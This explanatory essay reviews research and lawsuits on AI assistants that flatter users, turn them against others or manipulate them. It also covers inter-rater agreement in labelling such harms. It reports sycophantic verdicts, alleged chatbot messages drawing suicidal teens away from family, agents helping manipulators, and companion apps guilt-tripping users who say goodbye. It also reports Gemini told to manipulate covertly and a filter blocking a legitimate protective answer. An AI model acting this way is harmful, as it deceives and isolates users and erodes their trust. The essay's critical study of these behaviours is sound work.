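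An assistant can turn a user against someone by adding to the user's account of what happened or by ignoring part of it. Suppose a tenant has written to her landlord three times about a broken boiler without an answer. If the assistant tells her that he's probably breaking the law, it is describing a conflict that already exists. If it tells her that he's enjoying this, it adds a motive she didn't mention, and if it says that landlords only understand threats, it blames a whole group. Similarly, a man whose sister forgot his birthday may not need to hear that she doesn't value him, especially if he has just mentioned that she had a baby that week.

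But if a woman writes that her partner reads her messages, controls her money and has hit her, an assistant that tries to be balanced by asking her to consider his point of view may get her hurt. Advising her to leave will divide the couple, but that is different from isolating her. Isolation removes the other people in her life one by one, until she depends on whoever is left. Good advice about leaving an abuser usually leads to more contact with other people, such as a friend with a spare room, a refuge or a sister she hasn't been allowed to phone.

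An assistant hears only one side, and abusers sometimes describe themselves as the victim. It can't tell from text whether a user is doing this. It can still take a report of danger seriously while making its conclusions conditional on what the user has reported ("if he is checking your phone, then…"), and a real victim loses nothing by this.

The simplest form of divisive framing between groups is habitually writing favourably about "us" and unfavourably about "them". In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu and colleagues had 77 language models complete sentences that began "We are" or "They are". Nearly all the models with only pretraining, and some of those with further training, favoured "we" and were harsher about "they". Careful selection of training data reduced the difference. The study shows a pattern in how models write, but it doesn't show that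 the pattern turns people against each other, because the sentences involved no user and no dispute. Advice about real disputes is a more direct test of that.

### Taking the user's side

The best evidence on that comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 people, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't adjust the analysis to suit the results. The version published in *Science* in 2026 includes a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405.

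The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, sided with users. Some test cases came from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. In 2,000 posts where readers had blamed the writer, the models approved of the writer's conduct 51% of the time. On a separate set of statements about harmful acts, including deceit and forged signatures, they approved 47% of the time.

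News reports often repeat the study's headline figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans do. This seems to mean percentage points, because the researchers chose Reddit posts with a human approval rate of 0%, and a relative increase from zero can't be calculated.

In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels adapted from such posts. Each then read a reply that either approved of what they had done or agreed with Reddit users that they were wrong. On a seven-point scale, those who got the approving reply rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right than the others did, and were 1.45 points less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. Whether the reply was warm and chatty or neutral and machine-like made no difference to either result.

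The second experiment was closer to ordinary use. Another 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had set up one version of the chatbot to side with the user about as often as commercial models did, and another to disapprove. The effects were smaller but in the same direction: people who talked to the agreeable version felt 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to the disapproving one. The researchers had asked for fairly minor quarrels to avoid distressing anyone.

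In the experiment they added later, Cheng and colleagues told some of the 801 participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, though an AI wrote all the replies. Participants who were told it came from an AI trusted it less, but its approval swayed them just as much, so labeling replies "written by AI" probably wouldn't protect anyone.

The researchers also found, in an exploratory analysis, that in agreeable replies the assistant mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to consider that person's point of view. This suggests that an assistant can damage a relationship without criticising anyone. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones.

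People still preferred the agreeable replies. In the live chats, participants rated these replies 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. They often described the agreeable chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", although it had mostly repeated their own opinion.

The experiments compared only approval with disapproval, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but readers tended to take them as approval. In the chats about real quarrels, the researchers did not establish who had been at fault. Some of those 800 people had presumably been treated badly and had nothing to apologise for, and a chatbot that always disapproved would not have helped them. The evidence of harm is therefore stronger in the imagined quarrels, where outside readers agreed on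 who was wrong.

Most of the measures were also of what participants said they would do, when asked a few minutes later. Nobody checked whether they followed through, for example by phoning a sister. All the participants lived in the United States, and people in other cultures may have different ideas about when to apologise.

### Telling both sides they are right

Many of the same researchers built a test called ELEPHANT, described in *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025). It uses the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the good image of themselves that people try to keep up in company. The test checks whether a model protects the user's face too much by comforting without criticising, approving of bad conduct, hedging, offering only ways of coping, or accepting the user's description of the problem.

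Eight AI models accepted the user's framing in 90% of replies to personal questions, compared with 60% for human advisers. They gave emotional reassurance in 76% of replies, compared with 22% for the advisers. When one person admitted leaving bags of rubbish on a tree branch because a park had no bins, GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable".

When an assistant accepts a user's framing, it matters most to people outside the conversation. If someone asks how to approach a "difficult" coworker, an assistant that replies with tips for handling difficult people has accepted that the coworker is difficult. Agreeing too readily can spoil a good relationship. The test also counts the opposite mistake, excessive tact, which can keep someone in a bad one. When one user's boyfriend had been lying and had apparently stolen their medication, a human adviser wrote "End it", while GPT-4o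 recommended open communication and professional help.

For a later form of the test, researchers wrote a second version of each Reddit quarrel from the other person's point of view. A model that tells both people they did nothing wrong is siding with whoever is asking. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tried 1,000 of these pairs on four assistants in spring 2026. They used both the ordinary websites and the API, which software developers use to connect to a model. The table shows the share of pairs in which the assistant cleared both people.

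| Assistant | API | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Three of the four sided with both people more often on the website, which most of the public uses, than through the API. According to a review that Klem and Peters cite, 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy mainly used APIs, so earlier results may understate what ordinary users get. DeepSeek sided with both people much less often on its website. The researchers suggest that Chinese norms of social harmony may be part of the reason, but the same company made both versions, so culture alone can't explain the gap. The researchers couldn't see what instructions each website adds.

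In one pair of questions from the study, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks about the same evening. An assistant told each of them that they were not at fault. If they showed each other the answers, the argument would probably get worse.

Still, clearing both people can sometimes be reasonable. The assistants had to give one of two verdicts without explanation, so they couldn't say that nobody had done anything terrible. In the retelling, the mother also calls her night out "much-needed", which changes the story slightly. In a normal conversation, an assistant could have told the teenager that being annoyed was fair and that parents need evenings off.

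Still, the paired verdicts are the most reliable part of the study because they need no judge. GPT-4o labelled the replies for the other kinds of face-saving, and its labels agreed poorly with people's. In a sample of 100 replies, it labelled 53% as accepting the user's framing when they shouldn't have, while two human raters put the figure at 31% and 36%. The models also change quickly. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 as ChatGPT's default midway through data collection, and Klem and Peters had to set their collection software to keep selecting the old model.

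### Lawsuits over isolation from family

Several families have sued over conversations much worse than these. The allegations below come from their complaints, which give one side's account and quote only the messages that the families' lawyers chose.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that when Adam mentioned feeling close to his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother knew only the side Adam let people see, while ChatGPT had seen everything and was still there. They also allege that it discouraged him from leaving something in view that might have alerted his family to his plans. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused his death and told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

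In November 2025, the family of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old Texan, filed another suit against OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to keep away from his relatives before his suicide and told him he didn't owe his mother a message on her birthday. Another family sued the companion chatbot company Character.AI in Texas in December 2024. They allege that after their 17-year-old complained about limits on his screen time, a chatbot told him it could understand why some children kill their parents.

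Telling someone that they owe their mother nothing might be good advice if she had beaten them. The alleged messages look like isolation because they drew these young people away from their families without pointing them towards anyone else, and in the Raine case the alternative offered was the chatbot itself. Even if every quotation is accurate, that doesn't show whether the messages contributed to a death. A few terrible conversations among many millions can't show how common such messages are.

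### Helping a user isolate someone else

In those cases the alleged target was the user. A user can also ask an assistant to help isolate someone else, who may never use it. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) presents a test for this, designed with AI agents in mind. An agent can remember what upsets a person, draft messages to them and schedule the next one. Each step looks ordinary, so a check on single replies could easily miss their combined effect.

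Half of the test's 110 requests come from people trying to manipulate someone, such as a user who wants to keep a person "emotionally hooked" through repeated messages. The other half come from people being manipulated, including one who writes "I think this person is trying to isolate me" and asks what to do. A model that refused to discuss isolation at all would fail to help everyone in the second half.

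Tan and colleagues tried the requests on Llama 3.2, a small open model, running inside an agent program called OpenClaw with simulated tools and no internet access. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the replies. Llama gave harmful help with 69% of the manipulators' requests, but with only 2% of those from people seeking protection. Adding a general instruction to be safe lowered the first figure only to 60%. The wording often became gentler while the plan stayed the same. When one user complained that the other person was "pulling away" and asked how to regain control of the conversation, the reply was still aimed at regaining control.

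These rates are rough. When GPT-5.4 judged the manipulators' requests instead, it found harmful help in 36% of them. Three people who labelled a sample of replies agreed only moderately on which gave harmful help, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Isolation is one of six tactics in the test, which also include faking an identity and preparing someone to hand over money, and the researchers give no separate figure for it. A small model on somebody's own computer may behave quite differently from a commercial assistant with more safety training, but a manipulator could run such a model with nobody watching.

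The researchers then added a filter that replaced a reply with a refusal whenever the judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored it as harmful. GPT-4o-mini found no harmful help in the filtered replies, which is unsurprising because it had also chosen what to block. GPT-5.4 found none either, which is better evidence. But in the main test the filter was given information about which requests came from manipulators, which no real system would have.

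Without that information, the filter blocked 38 replies to manipulators and one to someone asking for protection. That user's chat partner had told them that they needed nobody else and that no one else understood them, and the user asked whether this was manipulative. Llama correctly pointed out the isolating language, but the filter blocked the answer because it discussed the tactic in detail.

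## Manipulation and guilt-tripping

Most people would call the isolating chat partner in Tan and colleagues' test manipulative but would struggle to explain why. The four most familiar philosophical definitions of manipulation each misclassify some cases.

Two definitions of manipulation each miss some cases. One is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason, as subliminal advertising supposedly does. This misses the case of a companion chatbot that falsely tells a user it will suffer if they log off. A user who believes this and stays out of kindness has reasoned well from a false claim. Others say that manipulation exploits a weakness, such as vanity or loneliness. This misses the case of a man who fakes a limp to get money from strangers, because he exploits their generosity, which isn't a weakness.

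Defining manipulation as hidden influence fits a lot of advertising but not open guilt-tripping. When a mother sighs that she'll manage Christmas on her own, her son knows exactly what she is doing and cancels his holiday anyway. Manipulation might also be defined as pressure that falls short of coercion, making it unpleasant but not impossible to refuse. By that definition, a woman who tells her husband every morning to get a lump checked is manipulating him, though she does it openly and for a good reason.

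*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, draws mostly on the first two ideas. It treats manipulation as harmful persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens someone's ability to reason, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. It also uses the philosopher Robert Noggle's idea that a manipulator puts the target into a "faulty mental state".

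Noggle's phrase suggests asking whether the person's new belief or feeling fits the facts. The strangers pity an injury that doesn't exist, and the chatbot's user worries about suffering that, as far as anyone can tell, won't happen. The husband's worry about the lump is justified. The mother's case is harder because it depends on what her son owes her, and families disagree about that.

An assistant that gets a train time wrong isn't being manipulative, even though it leaves someone with a false belief. Akbulut and colleagues exclude such cases with the word "deliberately", but it is hard to say whether an assistant does anything deliberately, just as it is hard to say whether it means to offend. In practice, the researchers look for particular tactics in the text, regardless of what the model intended. A simpler definition is that a reply is manipulative if it uses a false belief or misplaced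 feeling to steer someone.

### Persuasion, feelings and force

Suppose the baker's landlord runs a chatbot for his tenants, and it answers her claim for £1,140. The chatbot could persuade her by pointing to a clause in the lease that lets him charge for the roof. It could also appeal to her feelings by mentioning that a court case against someone she sees every week may be miserable, which is true and relevant to her decision.

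Asking a tenant "After everything he's done for your business, is this how you repay him?" is manipulative if all her landlord has done is collect the rent. It would be coercion to take away her options, for example by blocking her repair requests until she withdrew her claim.

Chatbots can rarely coerce anyone, because the user can close the window. Companion apps come closer because they control access to something the user has grown attached to. In a 2026 position paper, *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues report that some companions started arguments by accusing users of not really loving them. One user said arguments quickly used up their free messages, after which they had to pay to continue.

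Guilt-tripping means making someone feel that they are wronging the speaker or another person, to change what they do. Sometimes the guilt is deserved, as when an assistant reminds a man who promised to collect his daughter at six that she is waiting. Guilt-tripping is manipulative when the person has done nothing wrong, or when the guilt is out of proportion to the fault. Guilt-tripping is a good test case for definitions of manipulation because it doesn't require a lie and can work even on someone who recognizes it.

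### What companion apps reply to "goodbye"

Guilt-tripping a user for closing a companion app after a short chat is a fairly clear case of manipulation, because the user hasn't wronged the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that users said goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer companions. In very long conversations, the figure could exceed 50%.

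The researchers then tested six companion apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion, and send a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times on each app and read the replies. The apps' replies were real, but GPT-4o sent the 1,200 goodbyes that the abstract describes as "real farewells".

PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish, a wellbeing app that operates as a public benefit corporation, never did. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the other five apps. Including Flourish would lower it to 31%.

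The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The most common, "premature exit", made users feel they were leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"). "Emotional neglect" implied that leaving hurt the chatbot ("I exist solely for you, remember?"). Some replies pressed the user to answer a question, and others hinted at something the user would miss. Some used role-play to hold the user back ("Grabs you by the arm before you can leave"), and a few carried on as if nobody had said goodbye.

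Emotional neglect is the only category that is plainly guilt-tripping. It appeared in 21% of the manipulative replies, or about 8% of all goodbyes on the five apps. A friendly host might also say "You're leaving already?", so some replies like it may not be manipulative.

The companions' characters may explain part of the result. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and a character written as jealous will presumably act jealous. The conversations also lasted only four exchanges, so someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year may get different replies. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether these lines come from developers' instructions or from training, which can teach a model to manipulate if users' feedback rewards it.

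### Whether the tactics work

To find out whether such lines keep people talking, the researchers built their own companion, Jessie, using GPT-4. They had 1,161 American adults chat with Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied either politely or with one of five tactics, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. They didn't know that the researchers would pay them for the extra time.

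In another experiment, 1,137 people read a single goodbye and an invented app's reply, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows the results of both experiments and the share of the apps' manipulative replies that used each tactic. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics.

| Jessie's or the app's reply | Share of apps' manipulative replies | Seconds in chat afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit app (0–100) |
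|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral goodbye | – | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Premature exit | 34% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 21% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | 20% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | 16% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 13% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

All five tactics kept people in the chat longer than a polite goodbye did. The paper's headline increase of up to 14 times is in messages sent, and it is so large because people who got a polite goodbye sent almost none. Even the most effective tactic kept people less than a minute and a half longer on average.

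That tactic was a teaser ("before you go, I want to say one more thing"), and it worked by making people curious. The guilt trip was the least effective of the five. Feelings of guilt didn't explain why people stayed, whichever tactic Jessie used. De Freitas and colleagues had thought guilt might not play a role, because it usually depends on an established relationship and these people had known Jessie for 15 minutes. Anger explained some of the extra messages but not the extra time, which suggests that annoyed people sent a quick objection and left.

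Most of the people who replied still intended to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had sent at least one more message, and in 75% of them the participant repeated that they were going. Many were just being polite. One answered Jessie's pleas with "You have been more than enough". Another wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

In an experiment with 1,160 people, the researchers also compared five-minute and 15-minute chats and found that the teaser worked equally well after both. They didn't include the guilt trip, which seems the tactic most likely to depend on how long someone has known the companion.

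People who read the guilt trip also reported a much stronger intention to quit than those who read a neutral goodbye, and they were more inclined to warn others about the app and to think its maker deserved to be sued. Only the grab by the arm provoked a worse reaction. The teaser had no significant negative effect on any of these measures, even though readers rated it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. "You're leaving already?" had nearly the same results, but readers held the company slightly more liable for it, which the paper's discussion doesn't mention.

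These ratings came from people who had read one line from an app they had never used, so they don't show how many customers would leave. But some people who had talked to Jessie complained without prompting. On Reddit they called the goodbye "clingy" and "possessive", and one said it was like an ex-girlfriend who had threatened to kill herself if they left her. A company that cared only about keeping its customers would do well to drop the guilt trips and keep the teasers, which would make its goodbyes more pleasant but still manipulative.

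### When a sad goodbye is what the user wants

Some users will object that they chose a companion because it shows emotion. They see a sad goodbye as a sign that the product is working, and they would be dissatisfied if it ended every evening with "Session closed".

They are right in many cases. "I'll miss you, sleep well" is emotional, but it doesn't discourage anyone from going to bed. People pay to watch films that make them cry, and someone who sets up a role-play with a possessive vampire has more or less asked to hear "No, you're not going". A company that removed that line would spoil the story.

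But users may want a companion to sound sad without wanting it to make leaving difficult. A chatbot can say "I'll miss you" without pressing the user to stay, but if it says "Please don't leave, I need you!" it is asking them to change their plans for its sake. De Freitas and colleagues found that enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In the experiment with shorter and longer chats, the teaser raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale but did not significantly change how enjoyable people expected continuing to be. This is only weak evidence against the objection, because the participants were paid volunteers rather than people who had sought out a companion.

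Hiniker and colleagues interviewed people in romantic relationships with chatbots. One said they disliked how often their companion would suddenly say "Don't abandon me" in the middle of a cheerful conversation. Sometimes they comforted her. At other times they pressed the button for a new reply, then felt bad, as if they had "erased or ignored what she said". Guilt affected this user, who had a long attachment to lose. Another interviewee described her companion as "actually the one who needs companionship more", and being needed may be part of the appeal.

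The paper gives examples but no rates, so it doesn't show how many users feel each way. Flourish's record shows that a companion can let people leave, but people use it for their wellbeing, and users of romantic apps may want something different. A sensible compromise would let adults choose how needy a companion acts, provided it stops as soon as they say they really must go. Children need more protection than that. In one conversation that Hiniker and colleagues describe, someone mentioned a nine o'clock curfew, and a romantic companion replied, "Nah, just a few more minutes won't hurt".

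### What the EU bans

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, under certain conditions. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour, or be intended to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate clause bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm results or is likely.

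De Freitas and colleagues say that manipulative goodbyes fit the Act's description of subliminal techniques. That seems wrong, since the user can read every word of "Please don't leave, I need you!" The line might still count as purposefully manipulative. The Act's preamble covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, which would include many guilt trips. A company could reply that it had no such purpose, because the line emerged from training and nobody wrote it. Regulators would then have to decide how much weight to give the word "purposefully", since the Act also covers distortion that nobody intended.

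The requirement of significant harm is a bigger obstacle. In the experiment with Jessie, the guilt trip kept adults an average of 26 seconds longer than a polite goodbye, which is hardly significant harm. The harm might be significant if a companion used the same line every night on a lonely 15-year-old who began to lose sleep and stopped seeing friends. Under the preamble, harms that accumulate over time count, and the clause on age could apply too. So the ban probably doesn't cover most guilt-laden goodbyes, and to use it, a regulator would need evidence of what happened to users over months.

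### Attempts and effects

Akbulut and colleagues think that looking only for significant harm misses part of the problem. They call an attempt to manipulate someone a process harm, even if it fails, because it doesn't respect the person's ability to decide for themselves. If the attempt leads the person to a decision against their interests, they call that an outcome harm. Developers can look for attempts by reading a model's replies, but they need experiments with people to find out whether the attempts work.

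The DeepMind study measured attempts at manipulation and their effects, with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants gave their opinion on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest discussed the question with Gemini for at least five turns, without knowing it had instructions to argue for one side.

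The researchers told Gemini to use manipulative tactics in half of these conversations. In the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or make things up. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or investing part of their bonus.

A language model then checked the policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, blaming or maligning another group, raising doubts about other people or institutions, making users doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when Gemini was given only a goal.

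Even the lower figure doesn't show how often Gemini manipulates ordinary users, because most conversations involve no secret goal. In simulated conversations where the researchers just asked Gemini to help the user decide, which is closer to normal use, the rate was 1.9%. It was 22.3% when Gemini had only a goal and 64.5% when it was instructed to manipulate. Those two rates are more than double the ones with real participants, so 1.9% may also be too high.

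The study's definition of guilt is also broad. It includes making people feel that doing nothing is wrong, and the guilt can be deserved. An argument that a policy would cause sick people to lose their health cover might count, even if it were true. People also disagree about which replies contain these tactics.

The next table shows how many people changed sides after reading or hearing the case against their original opinion.

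| Topic | Read cards | Talked to Gemini with only a goal | Talked to Gemini with instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, instructions to manipulate more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies but had little effect on how many people changed sides. The difference between 46% and 49% could easily be chance, as could the similar difference in finance. Most of Gemini's success on these topics may have come from ordinary argument, since a chatbot, unlike a card, can respond to a person's particular doubts.

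Elsewhere, the instructions did help Gemini change people's minds about health supplements, and they strengthened the opinions of people who already preferred the fund Gemini favoured (49% moved substantially further towards it, compared with 42% without the instructions). But the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so it isn't clear whether more manipulation explains these results. The cards were also unusually persuasive in the health experiment, possibly because the researchers presented them as reviews from other people.

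Changing someone's mind isn't proof of manipulation, so Akbulut and colleagues call this measure "persuasive efficacy". Some participants may have heard a good argument and accepted it. But Gemini's secret goal was a problem even when its arguments were honest, because participants couldn't allow for its bias. On public policy, both versions of Gemini argued for one side, yet participants rated the version with only a goal 3.7 out of 5 for giving a balanced and objective perspective, and the version with instructions to manipulate 3.5.

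Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in people's opinions and behaviour, while blaming other groups and raising doubts about other sources were associated with more change of opinion. Perhaps guilt puts people off, as it did with Jessie. But Gemini may have used guilt more often on people who were already resisting, which would produce the same pattern. The researchers revised these figures after finding an error in how they had filtered the data, and they didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so the pattern is only suggestive.

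Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more likely to act on their opinions about health and policy, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus, even though fewer of them had strengthened those opinions. A developer that tested its model only on Americans could therefore misjudge its effect elsewhere. Participants in all three countries risked at most a few dollars, because manipulating people into doing themselves real harm would have been unethical.

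### Broader counts

Two benchmarks have measured related behaviour across many models, but their overall scores combine manipulation with other faults. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used 660 prompts to try to provoke "dark patterns", designs that influence users against their own intentions. It tested 14 models from 2024 or earlier and found dark patterns in 48% of conversations on average.

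The category closest to guilt-tripping was "user retention", at 77%. It means fostering a sense of friendship with the user, which the prompts asked for. In one, someone who has had a rough day says they could "really use a friend right now", so even a kind reply might count against the model. Two other categories involve hidden influence. In "sneaking", a model changes a text's meaning while correcting it, and in "brand bias", it favours its own maker's products. Sycophancy and pretending to be human can also involve manipulation. But the "harmful generation" category includes requests for content such as an essay praising starvation diets, which has little to do with manipulating the person who asked for it.

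*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with more realistic messages. The researchers collected 322 opening messages that people had sent to ChatGPT and had language models write 647 more based on real conversations. They checked whether the models' replies broke any of nine rules, making 3,147 checks per model.

In the first results, released in May 2026 and covering 22 models, GPT-5.5 did best, breaking the rules in 27.2% of checks. Claude Opus 4.7 broke them in about 31%. A later version added four models from September 2026, including Grok-4.7 (13.8%), GPT-6 Astra (19.2%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (28.6%). The researchers chose messages and checks that older models had failed, so these aren't failure rates for ordinary conversations.

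Only one of the nine rules is mainly about manipulation. It forbids "engagement hooks", which prolong a conversation, encourage return visits or foster emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. Two others forbid unsolicited flattery and presenting the chatbot as a replacement for human relationships, which can both be manipulative. Another, against deferring to users' mistaken beliefs, concerns sycophancy.

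The remaining five rules require the chatbot to be honest that it is a machine. It must not imitate human speech habits, talk as if it were one of "us" humans, invent a personal life or express emotions, and it must disclose that it is an AI when a user seems to think it is a person. By default, even "I'll miss you" would break the rule on emotions, though Huang and colleagues allow adults to ask for role-play.

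A model's total can be a poor measure of how manipulative it is. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra broke the rule about disclosing that they are AI more often than any other rule, in 53.1% and 58.9% of the relevant checks. Claude Opus 4.6 broke that rule in only 21% of checks but used engagement hooks in 36%. Most of the benchmark covers only replies to opening messages, so it can't show how these models respond when someone says goodbye.

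An engagement hook may be harmless. Hiniker and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Claude often ended their answers by offering more help, such as further ways to cook potatoes. These offers can be tiresome and may keep people chatting longer than they meant to, but a user can ignore them without feeling guilty.

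## How people judge subtle harm, and why they disagree

To count condescending or manipulative replies, researchers usually have two or more people label the same material and then check how often their labels match. The percentage of matching labels can mislead, because two people who each flag very few replies will agree about most replies even if they never flag the same one.

### Agreement beyond chance

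Suppose two raters read the same 100 replies. Each calls 20 of them condescending, but only 10 of their choices are the same.

| | B: condescending | B: not condescending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: condescending** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **A: not condescending** | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The raters agree on 80 replies, made up of 10 that both call condescending and 70 that neither does. But they would agree on many replies even if each had picked 20 at random. Both would then say yes to about 4 (20% of 20) and no to about 64 (80% of 80), so chance alone would produce 68% agreement. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the raters' improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

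kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low figure is fairer here because, of the 30 replies that at least one rater called condescending, the raters agreed on only a third.

Kappa also depends on how common the fault is. If each rater had called 50 replies condescending and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6. If each had called 10 replies condescending, with none in common, they would also have agreed on 80, but kappa would be slightly below zero.

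Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more raters. Krippendorff's alpha does too, and it also works when some ratings are missing, which is common when the raters are volunteers.

### What the published figures compare

*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) asked students whether dialogues from film scripts contained manipulation. *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) asked the same question about group conversations from the reality show *Survivor*. In *Incongruent Positivity* (Almajed and ALdayel, 2025), two trained raters flagged replies to troubled Reddit users that were dismissive, minimising or unrealistically cheerful. In *Hotter and Colder* (Friðriksdóttir, Nielsen and Einarsson, 2025), volunteers labelled Icelandic blog comments for 25 qualities, including mansplaining (a man explaining something to a woman as if she were ignorant).

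| Study | What was compared | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Three students per film dialogue | Fleiss' kappa | 0.596 |
| Khanna and colleagues | Five students per group conversation | Fleiss' kappa | 0.429 |
| Almajed and ALdayel | Two raters, milder problems | Cohen's kappa | 0.88 |
| Almajed and ALdayel | Two raters, severe problems, human replies | Cohen's kappa | 0.34 |
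| Almajed and ALdayel | Two raters, severe problems, model replies | Cohen's kappa | 0.28 |
| Friðriksdóttir and colleagues | Volunteers with each other, on mansplaining | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.07 or 0.28 |
| Friðriksdóttir and colleagues | A model with the volunteers' majority, on mansplaining | Cohen's kappa | 0.17 or 0.21 |

The Icelandic rows have two figures because the paper contradicts itself. Its text gives the lower ones and its results table the higher ones.

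The kappa of 0.596 for film dialogues is higher than the 0.375 in the invented example, but the raw agreement was about the same, so these scores don't rank the tasks from easy to hard. All three students gave the same answer on 2,915 of the 4,000 dialogues, so two of them agreed roughly 82% of the time on average. Their kappa is higher mainly because about 70% of the dialogues counted as manipulative, which made chance agreement lower. Wang and colleagues had searched for dialogues likely to contain manipulation. In a random sample of assistant replies, most of which are fine, the same raw agreement would give a much lower kappa.

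Almajed and ALdayel sorted the Reddit posts by forum, so "severe" means that a post came from a forum about grief or stress, whatever state its writer was in. The forums also differ in topic and in the sort of reply people give. The results may therefore not show that people find it harder to judge comfort when someone is in real distress, which is how Almajed and ALdayel interpret them. The model was Llama 3.2 1B, which is very small by current standards, so its replies may not resemble those of a commercial assistant.

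In the Icelandic study, GPT-4o mini first scored about 800,000 comments, and the volunteers mostly checked those with the highest or lowest scores, which should have been the clear cases. Yet mansplaining had the lowest agreement of all 25 qualities, both among the volunteers and between them and the model. For politeness, agreement between the model and people was about 0.8. Part of the gap arises because Friðriksdóttir and colleagues told the volunteers, but not the model, to count only men explaining things to women. The 0.17 for mansplaining therefore isn't a clean measure of whether a model can recognise condescension. The agreement among volunteers is also uncertain, since only 136 comments had more than one rating for mansplaining.

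### Why raters disagree

Some disagreement would disappear if raters knew more about the situation. The students who labelled *Survivor* conversations found anger and shaming fairly easy to identify, but struggled with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. A denial, for example, is manipulative only if it's false, and a transcript often doesn't show whether it is. Almajed and ALdayel give "Everyone goes through this" as an example of minimising a student's burnout, but a student who thought they were the only one struggling might find it a relief.

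Other disagreements come from unclear definitions. Friðriksdóttir and colleagues suspect that their volunteers used a narrower definition of "sympathy" than the model did, because Icelanders mostly use *samúð* for condolences after a death. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, describe a comment that scolds men for calling their girlfriends crude names. Three raters found it inoffensive, while two found it offensive, apparently because it repeats the names. Instructions on how to rate quoted language would probably have settled this. Raters of assistants need the same instructions, because an assistant has to repeat "nobody else understands you" to explain why saying it is isolating.

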